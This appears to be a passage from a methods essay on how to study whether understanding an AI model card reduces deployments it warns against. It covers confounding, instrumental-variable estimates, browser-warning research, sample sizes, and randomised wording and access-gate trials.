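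| Developers | Understood the card | Of these, made a warned-against deployment | Misunderstood the card | Of these, made a warned-against deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 experienced | 480 | 240 (50%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| 500 new | 320 | 64 (20%) | 180 | 63 (35%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 304 (38%) | 200 | 76 (38%) |

The overall off-label rate is 38% whether or not people understood the card, so a simple comparison would suggest that comprehension made no difference. The effect disappears in the overall rate because most of the people who understood the card were experienced developers, who deploy off-label more often.

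Comparing people with similar experience would solve the problem in this table, but probably only part of it in a real study, because years of experience are a crude measure of skill, confidence and willingness to take risks.

### Randomising the wording

A better solution is to randomly assign developers to read either the current wording or a clearer one. Both groups should then have about the same mix of experience, confidence and other traits, including unmeasured ones.

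In the example, a wording that everyone understood would raise comprehension from 80% to 100%. Warned-against deployment would fall from 38% to 35%, because half of the experienced developers and a fifth of the new ones would still go ahead. Dividing the 3-point drop by the 20-point rise gives 0.15, or 15 fewer warned-against deployments for every 100 more people who understand the card. This matches the 15-point effect built into the table. This is called an instrumental variable estimate, and it applies only to people whose understanding the new wording changes.

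The estimate is valid only if the new wording affects deployment solely by improving comprehension. A more alarming card could put developers off without teaching them anything, and the estimate would wrongly attribute that effect to comprehension. The new wording must also not confuse people who would have understood the old wording.

Research on browser warnings shows why the assumption matters. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned the page that Google Chrome shows when it cannot confirm that a connection to a website is private. In a survey, their new text raised the share of people who correctly identified the threat from 37.7% to 49.2%. In a separate field experiment, Chrome randomly showed users different versions of the page.

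| Text | Design | Stayed away from the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, on a grey background | 58.3% |

The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". This design had a large effect on behaviour, while the new text alone had an effect so small that it could easily be chance. A study that changed a model card's text and design together could therefore make the text look far more effective than it was. Researchers should keep the card's layout, length and position on the page as similar as possible across the versions they compare.

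The browser results are weak evidence that comprehension doesn't matter, though. The survey question had two possible answers, so 49.2% is about what guessing would produce, and the survey and the field experiment had different participants. Felt and colleagues ask whether better comprehension would change behaviour within the same group of people, which is also the open question about model cards.

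*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), which combined 243 results from 66 articles, also suggests that labels can change behaviour in ways other than improving comprehension. For labels that told people to cut down or stop, the average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 on comprehension and 0.18 on behaviour. For labels about using a product safely, it was 0.29 on comprehension and 0.39 on behaviour. Perhaps safety instructions remind people of what they already know. The study of model cards should include both kinds of statement, such as "do not use transcripts to choose treatments" and "have a person check every transcript".

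A randomised test would be expensive. Detecting the drop in off-label deployment from 38% to 35% would take about 8,100 people. Crisan and colleagues paid each analyst $125 for an hour, and at that rate the payments alone would come to about $1 million. If the clear wording raised comprehension by 50 points instead of 20, the expected drop in deployment would be 7.5 points, and about 1,320 people would be enough. Researchers should therefore start with a card that most developers misunderstand, because it leaves room for a gain that large.

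### Taking part changes what developers do

A developer who has just answered questions about a card's restrictions may follow them more carefully than usual. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) shows how much a task's instructions can matter. Ten participants were not told to store users' passwords securely, and none of them did. One said they had not thought the study was about security.

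The participants knew they were in a study, which may explain part of the result. But *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) describes a field study in which freelance developers also ignored password security unless someone prompted them. Many who did try used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Similarly, a developer might add a human check to a hiring tool and believe this satisfies the card, even though the reviewer approves every rejection without reading it.

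Bhat and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their tool for writing model cards. They reminded all 16 participants about model cards beforehand, so they could not tell whether the tool's own reminders would work outside the study.

Asking comprehension questions could affect what participants deploy, so a random half could answer them before deploying anything and the other half afterwards. If the half who answered early made fewer deployments that the card warned against, the questions probably served as a warning. Late answers may not show what people understood when they deployed the model, because they may have since forgotten the card or learned about the model's limits by using it.

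Researchers can also check how closely people read a model card without mentioning restrictions to them. Bhat and colleagues planted three inconsistencies between a model card and the code it described, then asked participants to improve the card. Thirteen of the 16 fixed only one, and nobody fixed all three. A study of off-label deployment could likewise include a harmless mismatch between a card's text and its sample code.

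Private use is harder to observe. Jewitt and colleagues searched only public Python code, so their search would miss a hospital's internal tool. Interviews and hosting records could fill some of the gap, but a developer who plans to ignore a restriction has a good reason to decline the interview and withhold the records. The study would then underestimate how often developers deploy models for uses the model card warns against. Its estimate of the effect of comprehension could also be wrong if people who knew they were breaking a restriction were the most likely to refuse.

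The researchers would also have to decide when to intervene. The Opill researchers intervened when people tried to buy the pill even though the label said they shouldn't use it. If a participant in this study were about to use unchecked transcripts to treat patients, the researchers should record that decision and then stop the deployment if they can.

### Which results would support which remedy?

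To compare remedies, the study would need four randomly assigned groups. The first would see a model card with no restrictions, the second a card with the current wording, and the third a card with clearer wording. The fourth would see the clearer wording and also have to describe their project before getting access to the model, which would be denied for uses the card warns against.

Removing a warning about medical use just to create the group with no restrictions would be wrong. Researchers could instead choose a low-risk model whose card has no restrictions yet and write some for the other groups. Such models are not rare, since a third of the popular cards that Wu and colleagues sampled had no detectable content on uses or risks. The "current wording" would then be a typical vague warning copied from similar cards.

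| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| The clearer wording improves comprehension and reduces warned-against deployment | Better wording |
| The clearer wording improves comprehension but barely changes deployment, and the gate reduces it | Gates |
| Deployment is about the same with no restrictions, the current wording and the clearer wording | The label makes no difference |
| The clearer wording reduces deployment without improving comprehension | The new wording, but not the idea that it works through comprehension |
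| The clearer wording changes neither comprehension nor deployment | Rewriting the card and testing it again, because the study has not tested the effect of comprehension |

A gate should count as a success only if it stops the warned-against use. If refused developers build the same product with a different model, the gate has protected only the first model's reputation. A fairly small trial could detect a large effect. For example, if the gate cut warned-against deployment from 35% to 20%, 136 people in each group would be enough.

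Showing that a label makes no difference requires a larger study, because a small one can easily miss a real effect. With 108 people per group and off-label deployment rates around 35%, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 13 points either way. About 700 people per group would narrow that to 5 points. Even a study of that size could miss a 3-point drop, which might be worth having because rewriting a card takes little effort.

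Researchers should also record why each deployer went against the card. If most of them had understood the card and tested the model carefully for their purpose, the developer should review their test results and consider whether the restriction is too broad, rather than clarify the wording or make the gate stricter.
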